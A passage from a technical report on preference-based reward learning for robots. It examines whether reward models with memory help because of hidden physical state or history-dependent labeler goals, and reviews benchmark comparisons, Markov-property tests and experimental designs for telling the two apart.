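| Four-legged robot in a maze | people | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | program | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Hopping and walking | people | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Hopping and walking | program | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm | people | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Robot arm | program | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

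The figures for the arm are success rates in per cent. The other figures are on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

In the maze, the transformer more than doubled the memoryless model's score on human labels. Its lead was almost as large on the program's labels, which depend only on a sum of Markovian rewards, so something other than history in the labels must explain most of it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses past steps to produce a reward that guides the agent better along the way. The results on the hopping and walking tasks look more like evidence of history dependence, because the transformer led by 21 points on human labels but by less than one on the program's. Memory alone wasn't enough to help, since the LSTM did worse than the memoryless model on the arm tasks.

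All these figures measure how well the trained agents did on the benchmark's task, not how many new human labels each reward model could predict. The agents had no memory of their own, so they couldn't have pursued a goal that required remembering earlier events. When Kim and colleagues gave the agents a little history by adding the previous step's predicted reward to their input, the transformer's average fell from 49 to 38 in the maze and from 84 to 77 in hopping and walking. They think the scores fell because the algorithm's settings had been tuned for agents without memory.

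The labelers' instructions required little memory either. They told labelers to mark down a robot that was falling or heading away from the goal, and to settle near-ties by the distance it had moved. Posture and heading can be judged from the present state, and distance is a sum over steps. The labelers often disagreed with the program, which could prefer a robot lying on its back because it was closer to the goal. These disagreements show that the benchmark's reward omits something people care about, but not that people care about the past.

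A further task did depend on history. Kim and colleagues wanted a one-legged robot to do two backflips in each jump, so the reward had to track the number of rotations. With 300 human comparisons, an agent trained on the transformer's reward learned the double backflip, but one trained on a memoryless reward did not. Doing exactly two flips per jump is a goal about a sequence of events, though the researchers picked this task because it was hard for memoryless rewards.

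### Whether the advantage held

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, reused the same human labels for the hopping, walking and arm tasks. They tuned the memoryless model more carefully and trained it on shorter pieces of the labeled clips. Its average over the eight tasks rose from 67.6 to 83.7, against 79.2 for the transformer, and it beat the transformer on five of them. On hopping and walking, it averaged 87.8, against the transformer's 83.7. The 21-point gap that had looked like a sign of history dependence was therefore due at least partly to a weak baseline.

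Hejna and Sadigh's own method also averaged 79.2, with less than a tenth of the transformer's parameters. It has no separate reward network and derives memoryless rewards from the agent's estimates of future value. The comparison was not quite even, because they took the transformer's scores from the original paper and didn't retune it. They also left out the maze, where the transformer had the largest lead.

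Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) included the maze in *Uni-RLHF* and collected labels from about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. They trained agents with three algorithms. The table gives average scores on human labels, and the last two columns show the transformer's lead over the memoryless model on each kind of label.

| Algorithm | Tasks | No memory | Transformer | Lead, human labels | Lead, program's labels |
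|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Locomotion | 73.3 | 69.1 | −4.2 | −3.8 |
| IQL | Maze | 55.9 | 56.1 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| IQL | Robot hand | 49.3 | 54.1 | +4.8 | +1.9 |
| CQL | Locomotion | 50.1 | 55.7 | +5.5 | +1.2 |
| CQL | Maze | 37.1 | 50.1 | +13.1 | +16.3 |
| CQL | Robot hand | 40.2 | 42.2 | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| TD3BC | Locomotion | 51.9 | 71.8 | +19.9 | −11.5 |
| TD3BC | Maze | 23.8 | 25.4 | +1.7 | −6.8 |
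| TD3BC | Robot hand | 1.8 | 5.6 | +3.8 | +2.8 |

The transformer outperformed the memoryless model on human labels in eight of the nine rows. But with IQL, the most consistent of the three algorithms, the averages over all 24 tasks were 60.2 for the transformer and 60.0 for the memoryless model. The last two columns are more informative, because if human labels contain something that only a model with memory can capture, the transformer's lead should be larger on them than on the program's labels. It was larger in seven rows. This is only weak evidence for history dependence, because human labels also contain more mistakes, and mistakes may affect the two kinds of model differently.

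A newer comparison seems at first to favour memory more clearly. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the crowd labels from *Uni-RLHF* to train a newer transformer reward model, and trained the agents with IQL. Agents averaged 77.4 on six locomotion tasks with the transformer and 60.7 with a memoryless model. On two maze tasks, the averages were 48.6 and 25.6. On five arm tasks, with labels from ten other people, they were 73.4% and 62.7%, although the memoryless model was slightly better at closing a window.

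However, the memoryless model of Yuan, Hao and colleagues had already averaged 81.2 on the same six locomotion tasks and 61.1 on the same two mazes, also with IQL. Both averages are higher than the newer transformer's. In the larger maze, one memoryless model scored 49.9 and the other 6.4. The two groups' training set-ups may have differed, so this is a rough comparison. Still, the gap between the two memoryless models is larger than the newer transformer's 30-point lead over its own baseline in that maze. Yuan, Wang and colleagues argue that judging a step in the maze requires long-range context, such as the robot's heading, but the heading is part of the robot's present physical state.

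Reward models with memory have therefore not consistently outperformed those without it on these benchmarks. When they do perform better, the cause could be something other than information missing from the model's input or a goal that depends on the order of events.

### Clips that start midway

Most of these labels are for short clips cut from longer runs, so neither the labeler nor the reward model has access to earlier events. Suppose a robot is carrying an opaque cup, the labeler cares whether it is full, and the reward model receives the cup's weight. A labeler who watches the whole run sees the robot fill the cup, so the model can predict the labels from the weight and needs no memory. If the clip starts later, the labeler has to guess, perhaps from whether the robot is coming from the direction of the tap in the first frame. To match that guess, the model has to remember the first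 frame, just as it had to remember the visit to the key zone when the labeler couldn't see the gripper.

Short clips can also hide real dependence on history. Nobody can judge from three seconds of video whether a robot kept a promise it made an hour ago. The reward model of Kim and colleagues receives only the latest 100 steps when it scores an agent, so it couldn't take such a promise into account either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences between whole trajectories, even though this makes it harder to work out which steps led to the label. It does so partly because Knox and colleagues found evidence, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, that people judge segments by regret.

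### Labelers who judge by regret

Whole trajectories avoid that problem because regret and summed reward usually agree on them. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward available from state $s$ onwards. In a deterministic world without discounting, the regret of a segment from $s_0$ to $s_n$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} R(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_n)\Big).$$

This is the negative of the sum of "optimal advantages" that *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses to define the regret model. If two complete runs start in the same state, $V^*(s_0)$ is the same for both and $V^*(s_n)$ is 0, so the run with more reward has less regret. Clips can start and end anywhere, so a clip with more reward than another doesn't always have less regret.

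Suppose a robot in a maze loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. In one three-step clip it goes from 10 steps away to 7, and in another from 5 steps away to 8. Each clip has a total reward of −3, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 6. A labeler who judges by regret prefers the first.

A memoryless model can fit this labeler by giving 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away, but only if its input shows which way the robot is moving. If the input contains only the position, the model needs memory of the previous position, and adding it improves the fit. Memory can also help when the outcome of an action is partly random. If the robot sometimes slips and the labeler judges each step by where the robot ended up, the state and action don't determine the score, but a model that can compare one position with the next can compute it.

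This may partly explain the results of the maze experiments. Kim and colleagues told their labelers to mark down a robot that was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the robot in the other clip, which is close to judging by regret. None of the comparisons above included a memoryless model of regret, so we can't tell from them how much of the transformer's lead such a model would have removed.

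*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern with five volunteers. They saw each clip's total reward on screen, but in pairs like the one the paper illustrates, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The paper gives no count of such pairs. Objecting to an indirect route fits regret well, but clumsiness may be a visible fault that the benchmark's reward ignores.

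### Standards that drift between queries

A labeler's standards may change during a session. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analysed scores that 50 people gave while watching agents learn three games. They suspected that people praise exploration early on but later expect the agent to head for its goal. They grouped similar behaviour using a pretrained image model and found that near-identical clips often had very different scores, most clearly in the two games that required more exploration. Their method therefore compares only clips from the same five-second window, during which they assume standards stay the same.

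Their plots show inconsistency but don't prove that drift caused it. Random mistakes would look similar, and so would differences between games that the images didn't show, since each clip had only three partial views.

A labeler's standards can drift over a session. A reward model's memory covers only one clip, but the clip can contain clues about when the labeler judged it. Suppose agents move jerkily early in training and smoothly later, and a labeler scores a detour +1 in the early clips and −1 in the later ones. A memoryless model that scores only the detour does best by predicting 0, which leaves a squared error of 1. A model with memory can recognize the early clips by their jerky start and predict every score correctly. It does this by inferring when the labeler scored each clip, even though the labeler did not care about the order of events within a clip.

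Asking labelers to compare clips removes some of this effect. If a labeler becomes stricter by the same amount for every clip, the change cancels out when they compare two clips at the same moment, but it doesn't cancel if they start to value different things. When researchers pick clips at random from a fixed set, as Kim and colleagues did, the timing of a label is unrelated to the clip's content, so drift acts mostly as noise.

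Disagreement between labelers does not necessarily give a model with memory an advantage either. When Yuan, Wang and colleagues drew the same number of labels from 100 people instead of 10, their transformer's performance fell more than the memoryless model's.

### What a better fit can mean

People's ratings of their own experiences commonly depend on more than a sum over moments. There is much less evidence that their judgements of short robot clips do. A goal such as "two flips per jump" clearly requires memory, but on standard locomotion, maze and arm tasks, well-tuned memoryless models have often done as well as transformers. None of these studies measured how many human labels depend on the past once the physical state is known. To estimate that, researchers would have to give both kinds of model the complete state and compare their predictions on new labels. For tasks like these benchmarks,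 a reasonable starting assumption is that strong dependence on history is the exception. That assumption doesn't extend to long tasks involving promises or fairness, which the benchmarks don't cover.

Even a clear advantage in predicting labels wouldn't identify the cause, because memory can also capture what labelers notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of choosing one option over another as

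$$\eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value on careful reflection, $\beta$ is how much attention the labeler pays, and $\eta$ is a default tendency such as favouring whichever option comes first. All three can vary from one comparison to the next. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot in general separate them, however many there are.

For example, suppose a labeler is twice as attentive when both clips open with a fall, which doubles the log-odds in those comparisons. A model with memory can match them by doubling the reward of every step in a clip that opens with a fall, and the weights in Kim and colleagues' formula could easily do this. Another labeler might be equally attentive throughout but believe that a robot's behaviour matters twice as much after a fall. Both would give the same labels with the same probabilities, but only the second wants the robot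 to take extra care once it has fallen.

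## What recorded trajectories and labels can show about the cause

Suppose a designer has recorded runs and labels, knows that memory improves the fit, and cannot collect more data. How much the designer can learn about the cause depends mostly on what the labeler knew. If the labeler knew only the observed history, the designer cannot tell from the labels alone whether the state is missing information or the objective depends on the sequence of events. If the labeler knew more, other parts of the record, such as what the robot does next, may reflect that extra knowledge.

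### Two explanations with the same labels

The example with the key proves the first point. This derivation is new to this report. Suppose the gripper tries to pick up the key once, on the robot's first visit to K, and succeeds 60% of the time. The key opens nothing, so later events don't reveal whether the attempt worked. Both the reward model and the labeler get only positions.

One possible labeler wants the robot to hold the key when it reaches the treasure. Unable to see the gripper, this labeler gives each arrival at T its expected value, which is 0.6 after a visit to K and 0 before one. Another possible labeler wants the robot to visit K first, whatever it ends up holding, and gives 0.6 for each arrival at T after a visit. If $V_t$ is 1 when the robot has visited K by step $t$ and 0 otherwise, both labelers value a run at

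$$G(H) = \sum_{t:\ \text{arrival at T}} 0.6\, V_t .$$

They therefore give every run the same score. If they also make the same kinds of mistakes, or choose between runs by the same Bradley–Terry formula, every possible label $y$ has the same probability under both. As long as the labeler's goal doesn't affect which runs enter the archive, the evidence for one explanation over the other is

$$\frac{P(\text{archive} \mid \text{key})}{P(\text{archive} \mid \text{visit})} = \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid H_i, \text{key})\, P(H_i)}{P(y_i \mid H_i, \text{visit})\, P(H_i)} = 1 .$$

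A designer who initially thinks the key is three times as likely an explanation as the visit should still think so after a million labels.

However, the two goals differ in kind, because only the visit goal is sequence-dependent. If the gripper fails, a run from K to T is worth 0 to the labeler who wants the key, but still 0.6 to the one who wants the visit.

The same construction works for any hidden-state model in which the labeler judges from the observed history. The expected return given that history is a function of the history, and someone could want that function for its own sake. Such a person may be hard to imagine, which is a good reason to favour the hidden-state model, but that reason doesn't come from the labels.

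Watching an expert act, instead of collecting labels, has a related limit. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, try to recover a reward machine from how an optimal agent behaves after each sequence of events. If the agent acts differently in the same environment state after two sequences, the machine must be in a different state after each. Identical behaviour doesn't show whether the machine's states are the same, so the method can only narrow the machine down to a class of machines that all produce the same behaviour. Even recovering the exact machine wouldn't identify the cause in the key room, because the machine is the same whether the reward depends on the key or on the visit.

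### Whether observations need history

The archive also contains the observations, so a designer can check whether predicting the next one requires memory. If it does, the input omits some physical state that affects the future.

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed a statistical test for this. Write $x_t = (o_t, a_t)$ for the observation and action at step $t$. One model predicts forwards, from the present pair to the next observation, and another predicts backwards, from the present pair to the previous one. Each prediction leaves an error. If the present contains everything relevant, the two errors are unrelated, so that

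$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(o_{t+q+1}) - \hat f(x_{t+q})\big)\big(g(x_{t-1}) - \hat g(x_t)\big)\Big] = 0 .$$

Here $\hat f$ is the forward prediction, $\hat g$ is the backward prediction and $q$ is a gap of zero or more steps. The functions $f$ and $g$ are random sine and cosine waves of the data, so the test can detect relationships that a simple correlation would miss. Shi and colleagues used 100 random pairs of waves and gaps of up to eight steps, took the largest deviation from zero, and compared it with what chance would produce. The average is zero if either prediction model is correct, which makes the test less sensitive to errors in the other.

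To find out how much memory is needed, they repeat the test with increasingly long windows. The "present" is first the latest observation, then the latest two observations and the action between them, and so on. They stop at the first window for which the test finds no violation. If it still finds one with the longest window, they conclude that the process is partially observable.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

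- The agent follows a fixed rule that uses only the current observation.
- The statistics of the process stay the same over time, although Shi and colleagues show how to relax this.
- In very long recordings, the influence of the starting point fades quickly.
- The squared errors of the prediction models shrink faster than one over the square root of the amount of data.

To infer hidden state from a violation at every window length, they also assume "faithfulness", which rules out hidden influences that cancel exactly. The assumption about the agent's rule can easily fail in robot recordings. If a human operator steers by watching the gripper, earlier moves help predict later ones even when the current position is known. The backward model then no longer protects against errors in the forward model, and those errors may be mistaken for a need for memory.

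Shi and colleagues tried the test on simulated diabetes patients whose blood glucose depended on the previous four hours. With windows of four hours or more, the test raised false alarms at about the intended rate. With shorter windows, it detected the missing history more often as the number of patients grew. They then tested eight weeks of hourly records from six real patients, with glucose, food and exercise as the observation and the insulin dose as the action. For each window length, they computed a p-value, the probability of a deviation at least as large as the one observed if the window were long enough. The p-values for windows of one to four hours were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. The procedure stopped at four hours, the first window with a p-value above the threshold of 0.01. A treatment policy learned with that window had an estimated value of −52.57, the best of ten window lengths,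 compared with −90.82 for a policy that used only the latest hour.

Undigested food and unabsorbed insulin are plausible hidden states here. A standard puzzle gives a cleaner check because its hidden variable is known. A tiger waits behind one of two doors, and each time the agent listens, it hears the right location with probability 0.7. When the record contained only the sounds, the test usually detected the need for history. When Shi and colleagues added the tiger's true location to the observation, the rejection rate fell to about the false-alarm rate.

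For a reward model, the designer should leave the labels out of this test. Shi and colleagues count the reward as part of the observation, or compute it from the observations, so a violation could come from the reward or from the rest of the observation. Without labels, a violation shows that the input omits some physical state, but not that the labeler cares about that state. For example, a kitchen robot's hidden battery charge may affect how the robot moves, while the labeler only wants Ana and Ben to take turns.

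Finding no violation is even weaker evidence. A spectator variable affects reward but never later observations, so it produces no violation. Tests can also miss real violations. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that these tests are much harder when the conditioning variables are continuous. Each step added to the window adds more conditioning variables. *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (2023) uses deep generative models to make the predictions in a related test.

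Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a score for how severely observations violate the Markov property, rather than a yes-or-no test. A flexible model first predicts the next observation from the current one, and a simpler model then checks whether the two preceding steps reduce the remaining error. Mysore added noise that persisted from step to step to 16 combinations of environment and learning algorithm. As the persistence increased, the score rose significantly in seven combinations but fell in eight, because in small environments the flexible model had already captured the signal. The score also stayed near zero for untrained agents, which Mysore takes as a sign that it doesn't give false positives. But the same noise made those observations non-Markovian too, so the result also shows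 how much detection can depend on which agent produced the recordings.

### Whether labels predict what happens next

A labeler who can see the gripper may give away what it holds. Suppose that in a version of the room where the key matters later, the robot goes to K and then T, the labeler scores that segment, and the robot then tries a chest that opens only with the key. The history gives a 60% chance that the robot has the key. If the labeler scores 1 for holding it and 0 otherwise, but gives the wrong score 10% of the time, then

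$$P(\text{chest opens} \mid \text{score } 1) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 0.93,$$

$$P(\text{chest opens} \mid \text{score } 0) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} \approx 0.14 .$$

The score helps predict the chest even though every run has the same history. If the labeler saw only positions, the probability would be 0.6 after either score.

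More generally, let $u$ be the hidden state and $z$ a later observation that the label does not influence. Then

$$P(z \mid H, y) = \sum_u P(z \mid H, u)\, P(u \mid H, y), \qquad P(u \mid H, y) \propto P(y \mid H, u)\, P(u \mid H) .$$

If the label $y$ doesn't depend on the hidden state $u$ once the history $H$ is known, then $P(u \mid H, y) = P(u \mid H)$, and the label adds no information about $u$. So once the history is known, the label and the later observation can be linked only if hidden state affects both.

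Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test of this form in *Auditing for Human Expertise* to find out whether human experts use information that an algorithm lacks. They pair cases with identical recorded features and randomly swap the experts' judgements within each pair. If the judgements contain no further information, swapping shouldn't systematically make them worse.

They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score uses nine recorded facts about each patient, and doctors decide whom to admit. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed an error in two. The doctors must therefore have known something else, such as who was taking blood thinners. Yet their decisions were right 55% of the time, while a cut-off on the risk score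 was right 79% of the time. A noisy labeler's labels can likewise reveal hidden state even if the labeler is not a good judge overall.

To use the test on a reward model, the designer would match runs with the same observed history and swap their labels. Long histories seldom match exactly, and Alur and colleagues warn that their method doesn't extend easily to inputs with many variables. They suggest instead fitting one prediction model with the human judgement and one without, then comparing the two on new cases.

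If the labeler has seen the later events, the link between them and the label is trivial. The label also must not influence those events. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Discretion in the Loop* when studying college advisers, whose interventions are meant to change how students do. A student's grades may improve after an adviser recommends tutoring because the adviser recognised a student who was about to recover, or because the tutoring worked. Schechtman and colleagues found five kinds of intervention that were linked to later outcomes beyond what the recorded features explained, and the advisers' notes mentioned money troubles and personal circumstances that an algorithm wouldn't have known about. But they also prove that observational data alone cannot establish that an action was expertly chosen. The same problem arises in robot recordings if an engineer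 repairs grippers that get low scores. It's safer to record the later events before anyone acts on the labels.

A link can also arise when the labeler's goal is sequence-dependent. Suppose the reward model receives clips that begin after the visit to K, but the labeler watched from the start and wants the visit for its own sake. Robots that visited K often hold the key, so the labels predict whether the chest will open. The labeler knows about a past event that the clip omits, and the key is only one effect of that event.

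### Different labels for identical histories

When runs have identical observed histories, their labels should differ only by noise unless the labeler knew something more. If $I$ stands for that extra information, the variation in the labels has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid H) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid H, I) \mid H\big]}_{\text{repeat-label noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid H, I] \mid H\big)}_{\text{extra information}} .$$

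Asking the same person to judge the same recording twice, with the same information visible both times, gives an estimate of the noise in the labels.

Labeling the same recording twice separates two labelers who looked identical earlier. The first can see whether the key is missing, which happens in one room out of five. The second wants the visit but makes a random mistake one time in five. Both give the run C, K, C, T, C a score of 1 in 80% of rooms, so two labels from different rooms agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$ for either labeler. Two labels of the same recording always agree for the first labeler, but agree only 68% of the time for the second.

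Real labelers can be about that inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own questions, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68% of cases overall, in 74% where they had first called one reply much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two replies were on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. The amount of noise depends heavily on the task, so a designer can't use a noise estimate from another study.

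The comparison should also be between labels from the same person, because pooling labels from many people could make differences of opinion look like hidden state. In the similarity study, people agreed with each other much less than they agreed with themselves when they repeated a judgment. Agreement between people on overall similarity was only 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

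Repeat labels need careful design as well. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish people who have no real opinion from people who form one on the spot. Repeating an item in a later session can expose the first group, and rewording it can expose the second. Neither check exposes a labeler who consistently misunderstands the question, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "informative". Inconsistent labelers can also change the overall result. In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, removing the least consistent labelers reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

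If the labels vary more than they do across repeats of the same recording, the labeler used something missing from the history. It may be a physical fact, an event before the recording began, or a standard that changed between sessions. If the labels don't vary more, the labeler probably knew nothing relevant beyond the history, in which case the key and the visit are indistinguishable.

### Separate memories for rewards and transitions

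Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, split the memory between two learned automata. The usual reward machine tracks what affects the reward, and a second automaton, which they call a transition machine, tracks what affects the next observation.

Their example has a corridor and three rooms, and the agent sees only which of these it is in. It must collect a key from one room to enter a locked room with a toilet. After reaching the toilet, it earns a reward of 1 for sitting on a sofa in the third room. Sitting down too early ends the episode with no reward. Two predictions depend on the past:

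| What the agent sees and does | Relevant past event | Prediction if it has happened | Prediction if it hasn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in the corridor, moves up | Collected the key | Enters the locked room | Stays in the corridor |
| Is in the sofa room, sits down | Reached the toilet | Reward of 1 | Reward of 0 |

The reward machine needs two states, "toilet reached" and "toilet not reached". It doesn't need to track the key, because the key doesn't affect the reward for sitting on the sofa. An agent with only this machine would have no record of whether it still had to fetch the key. The transition machine tracks that with two states of its own.

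To learn either machine, Wu and colleagues start with a separate state for each recorded sequence of events. They then merge states unless doing so would create a conflict, where the same observation and action lead to different results. The result is the next observation for the transition machine and the reward for the reward machine. If the recordings contain enough conflicts to tell every pair of different states apart, the method finds the smallest correct machine.

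Sometimes the memory needed to predict transitions is also needed to predict rewards. Suppose the agent instead earns its reward on entering the locked room. Moving up from the corridor then earns 1 with the key and 0 without it, so a reward machine learned on its own needs two states. Wu and colleagues learn the transition machine first and add its state to the observation. Once the observation includes whether the agent has the key, the reward needs no further memory. In a test on a 25-by-25 grid, this step reduced the reward machine from 15 states to 2 with 10,000 recorded runs, and from 218 states to 2 with 1,000 runs.

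The split shows which predictions need memory, but not why. By definition, anything that affects what happens next belongs to the physical state, so memory in a transition machine always stands for something physical. Memory in a reward machine could stand for either a hidden physical state or a history-dependent goal. "Toilet reached" might represent whether a person's bladder is full, or whether they have followed a household rule to use the toilet before settling on the sofa. Wu and colleagues assume throughout that rewards depend on a hidden state, so the question doesn't arise in their formulation.

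Adding the transition machine's state can hide a sequence-dependent objective. Suppose the labeler rewards the agent when it enters the locked room, but does so because the agent visited the key room first, which the labeler values as a courtesy to whoever works there. In the recordings, every agent that enters the locked room has visited the key room. The transition machine already tracks that visit to predict whether the door will open, so its state also predicts the labels, and the reward machine needs only one state. A designer might then conclude that the labeler cares only about the physical state.

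The method also needs a deterministic environment and a reward at every step. A designer with only one label per trajectory would first have to divide that label among the steps, and the earlier results on Lunar Lander and Timer showed that this can be unreliable.

### Reading the results together

Suppose memory improves the fit on complete histories and the designer has enough data to trust each test. If yes-or-no labels are linked to later observations, they must also vary beyond repeat noise, so only six patterns are possible.

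| Do observations need history? | Do labels predict later observations? | Do labels vary beyond repeat noise? | What the designer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The labels cannot separate the causes. A spectator variable that the history determines gives this pattern, and so does a sequence-dependent objective. |
| Yes | No | No | The input omits physical state, but the labeler apparently knew no more than the history shows. Either cause is possible. |
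| No | No | Yes | The labeler used something the history lacks, such as a spectator variable, an unrecorded event or a changed standard. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The input omits physical state, and the labeler used something the history lacks. Nothing shows that these are the same thing. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The labeler saw a fact about which earlier events contain no evidence. Memory can't supply it, so memory must help for another reason. |
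| Yes | Yes | Yes | The labeler knew about the hidden state or about events that shaped it. Missing state may be the only cause, or both causes may be present. |

The key task of Early and colleagues belongs in the top row because its key is a spectator variable determined by the robot's past positions. All three tests would be negative, as they would for a labeler who wanted the visit.

The bottom row is the best evidence that missing state contributes, but it doesn't show how much. A labeler who gives half a point for holding the key and half a point for the visit would produce the same pattern as one who cares only about the key.

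### When a later event reveals the hidden state

The designer can learn more from some archives. Suppose the robot always tries the chest after the labeled segment, and the chest opens exactly when the robot has the key. The designer can then tell which past runs ended with the robot holding the key, and can use the failed pick-ups to compare runs that differ in whether the robot made the visit but not in whether it had the key. The table shows the average scores that four labelers would give.

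| Recorded run | Wants the key, sees the gripper | Wants the visit | Wants both equally, sees the gripper | Wants the key, sees only positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K then T, chest opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| K then T, chest stays shut | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| T without K, chest stays shut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both kinds of run where the chest stays shut, the robot reaches the treasure without the key. If these two kinds of run score the same and runs with an open chest score higher, as in the first column of scores, the visit matters only because it can give the robot the key, and missing state explains the need for memory.

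If the two scores differ, the explanation is less certain. The last labeler scores them differently only because that labeler can see only positions. A labeler who wants the key and can see the gripper half the time would give average scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0, much like a labeler who wants both the key and the visit. A designer can therefore use such records to rule out a separate wish for the visit, but can't establish one without also knowing what the labeler saw.

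The method also depends on the later event revealing the hidden state accurately. Suppose the chest jams 10% of the time when the robot has the key. The robot then had the key in about 13% of the runs with a visit and a shut chest. A labeler who cares only about the key would give those runs an average of 0.13, against 0 for runs without a visit. The visit appears to matter in itself only because the chest is an imperfect measure of whether the robot had the key.

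### A parallel from labour economics

Economists met a similar problem in studies of employment. People who have been unemployed are more likely to become unemployed again. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two explanations. Unemployment may change a person's skills, preferences or opportunities, which Heckman calls true state dependence. Or people may differ in lasting ways that the data don't record, so that past unemployment only helps to identify who was already at risk. Heckman calls this spurious state dependence.

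Heckman illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls, where drawing red stands for experiencing the event. In one scheme, each person's urn has a different mixture that never changes. In another, everyone starts with the same mixture, and drawing a red ball adds more red ones. In both, people who have drawn red before are more likely to draw it again.

Records that follow each person over time can distinguish these two schemes. Suppose everyone starts with one ball of each colour, and each red draw adds another red ball. Drawing red then black has probability $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$, while drawing black then red has probability $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. If the urns differed from person to person but did not change with the draws, the two sequences would be equally common.

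This evidence disappears if the rule is changed slightly so that every draw adds a ball of the colour drawn. Both sequences then have probability $\tfrac16$, and every sequence of any length is exactly as likely as it would be in a population with fixed urns whose shares of red were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Following each person for longer would therefore not show whether the urns change or stay fixed, just as more labels would not help with the key and the visit.

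Heckman studied whether married women had jobs. For women past their childbearing years, having worked before made later work more likely, even after allowing for unrecorded differences between the women, but methods that handled those differences badly greatly overstated the effect. The differences also faded over time, so treating them as permanent gave wrong results too. Reward designers risk the same errors when they control for hidden state with a rough measure, such as a chest that sometimes jams.

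The parallel is limited because Heckman's true state dependence includes changes in the world as well as changes in what people want. It covers both a visit that puts a key in the gripper and a visit that satisfies a labeler's wish for courtesy. A designer who proves that the visit itself matters, and isn't just a sign that the robot already had the key, still has to find out whether it matters because of what the robot now holds or because of what the labeler wanted.

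## Experiments that separate the causes

In the key room, a robot that visits the key zone usually leaves with the key, so ordinary runs provide little evidence about whether the labeler wants the visit or the key. An experimenter can separate the two by handing the robot a key at the door, or by making it lose the key on the way to the treasure, and then collecting new labels.

### Adding the suspected variable

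The easiest design changes only the reward model's input, not the robot. Suppose half the runs go to K and then T, and the other half go to T and then K. The gripper picks up the key on 60% of visits, and the labeler can see whether it does. The experimenter fits four reward models to the same labels and compares their errors on new runs. With noise-free labels and plenty of data, the mean squared errors would be as follows.

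| What the reward model receives | Labeler wants the key | Labeler wants the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Position and history | 0.12 | 0 |
| Position and key | 0 | 0.10 |
| Position, key and history | 0 | 0 |

When the model receives only positions, history helps with either labeler. When it also receives the key's state, history helps only with the labeler who wants the visit. For that labeler, a model without history still has an error of 0.10, which comes from the 40% of runs where the pick-up fails. In those runs the gripper stays empty, so both orders contain the same physical states, but the labeler scores one order 1 and the other 0.

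The test depends on some visits failing to yield the key. In the Key task of Early and colleagues, every visit yields the key, so adding the key to the input would remove the need for history whether the labeler wanted the key or the visit. Adding a variable that only records the visit, such as a counter on the key zone's door, would have the same effect. The added variable must be able to differ between runs with the same path.

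### The handed key and the lost key

A more direct test varies the path and the state separately. In the handed-key run, a person at the door gives the robot the key, and the robot goes to the treasure without visiting K. In the lost-key run, the robot visits K, picks up the key and drops it through a floor grate on the way to T. The labeler sees the key fall, but the reward model receives the same positions as in an ordinary run.

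| Run | Wants the key | Wants the visit | Gives half a point for each | Wants a key collected from K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: visits K, keeps the key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Handed key: no visit, has the key | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lost key: visits K, arrives without the key | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| No visit and no key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both tests are worth running because either one alone would mislead an experimenter about the last labeler. This labeler might require robots to sign keys out at the key zone, and so give no reward to a robot that visits the zone but loses its key, or to one that is handed a key without visiting. An experimenter who ran only the lost-key test would conclude that the labeler wants the robot to have the key, and one who ran only the handed-key test would conclude that the labeler wants it to visit the zone.

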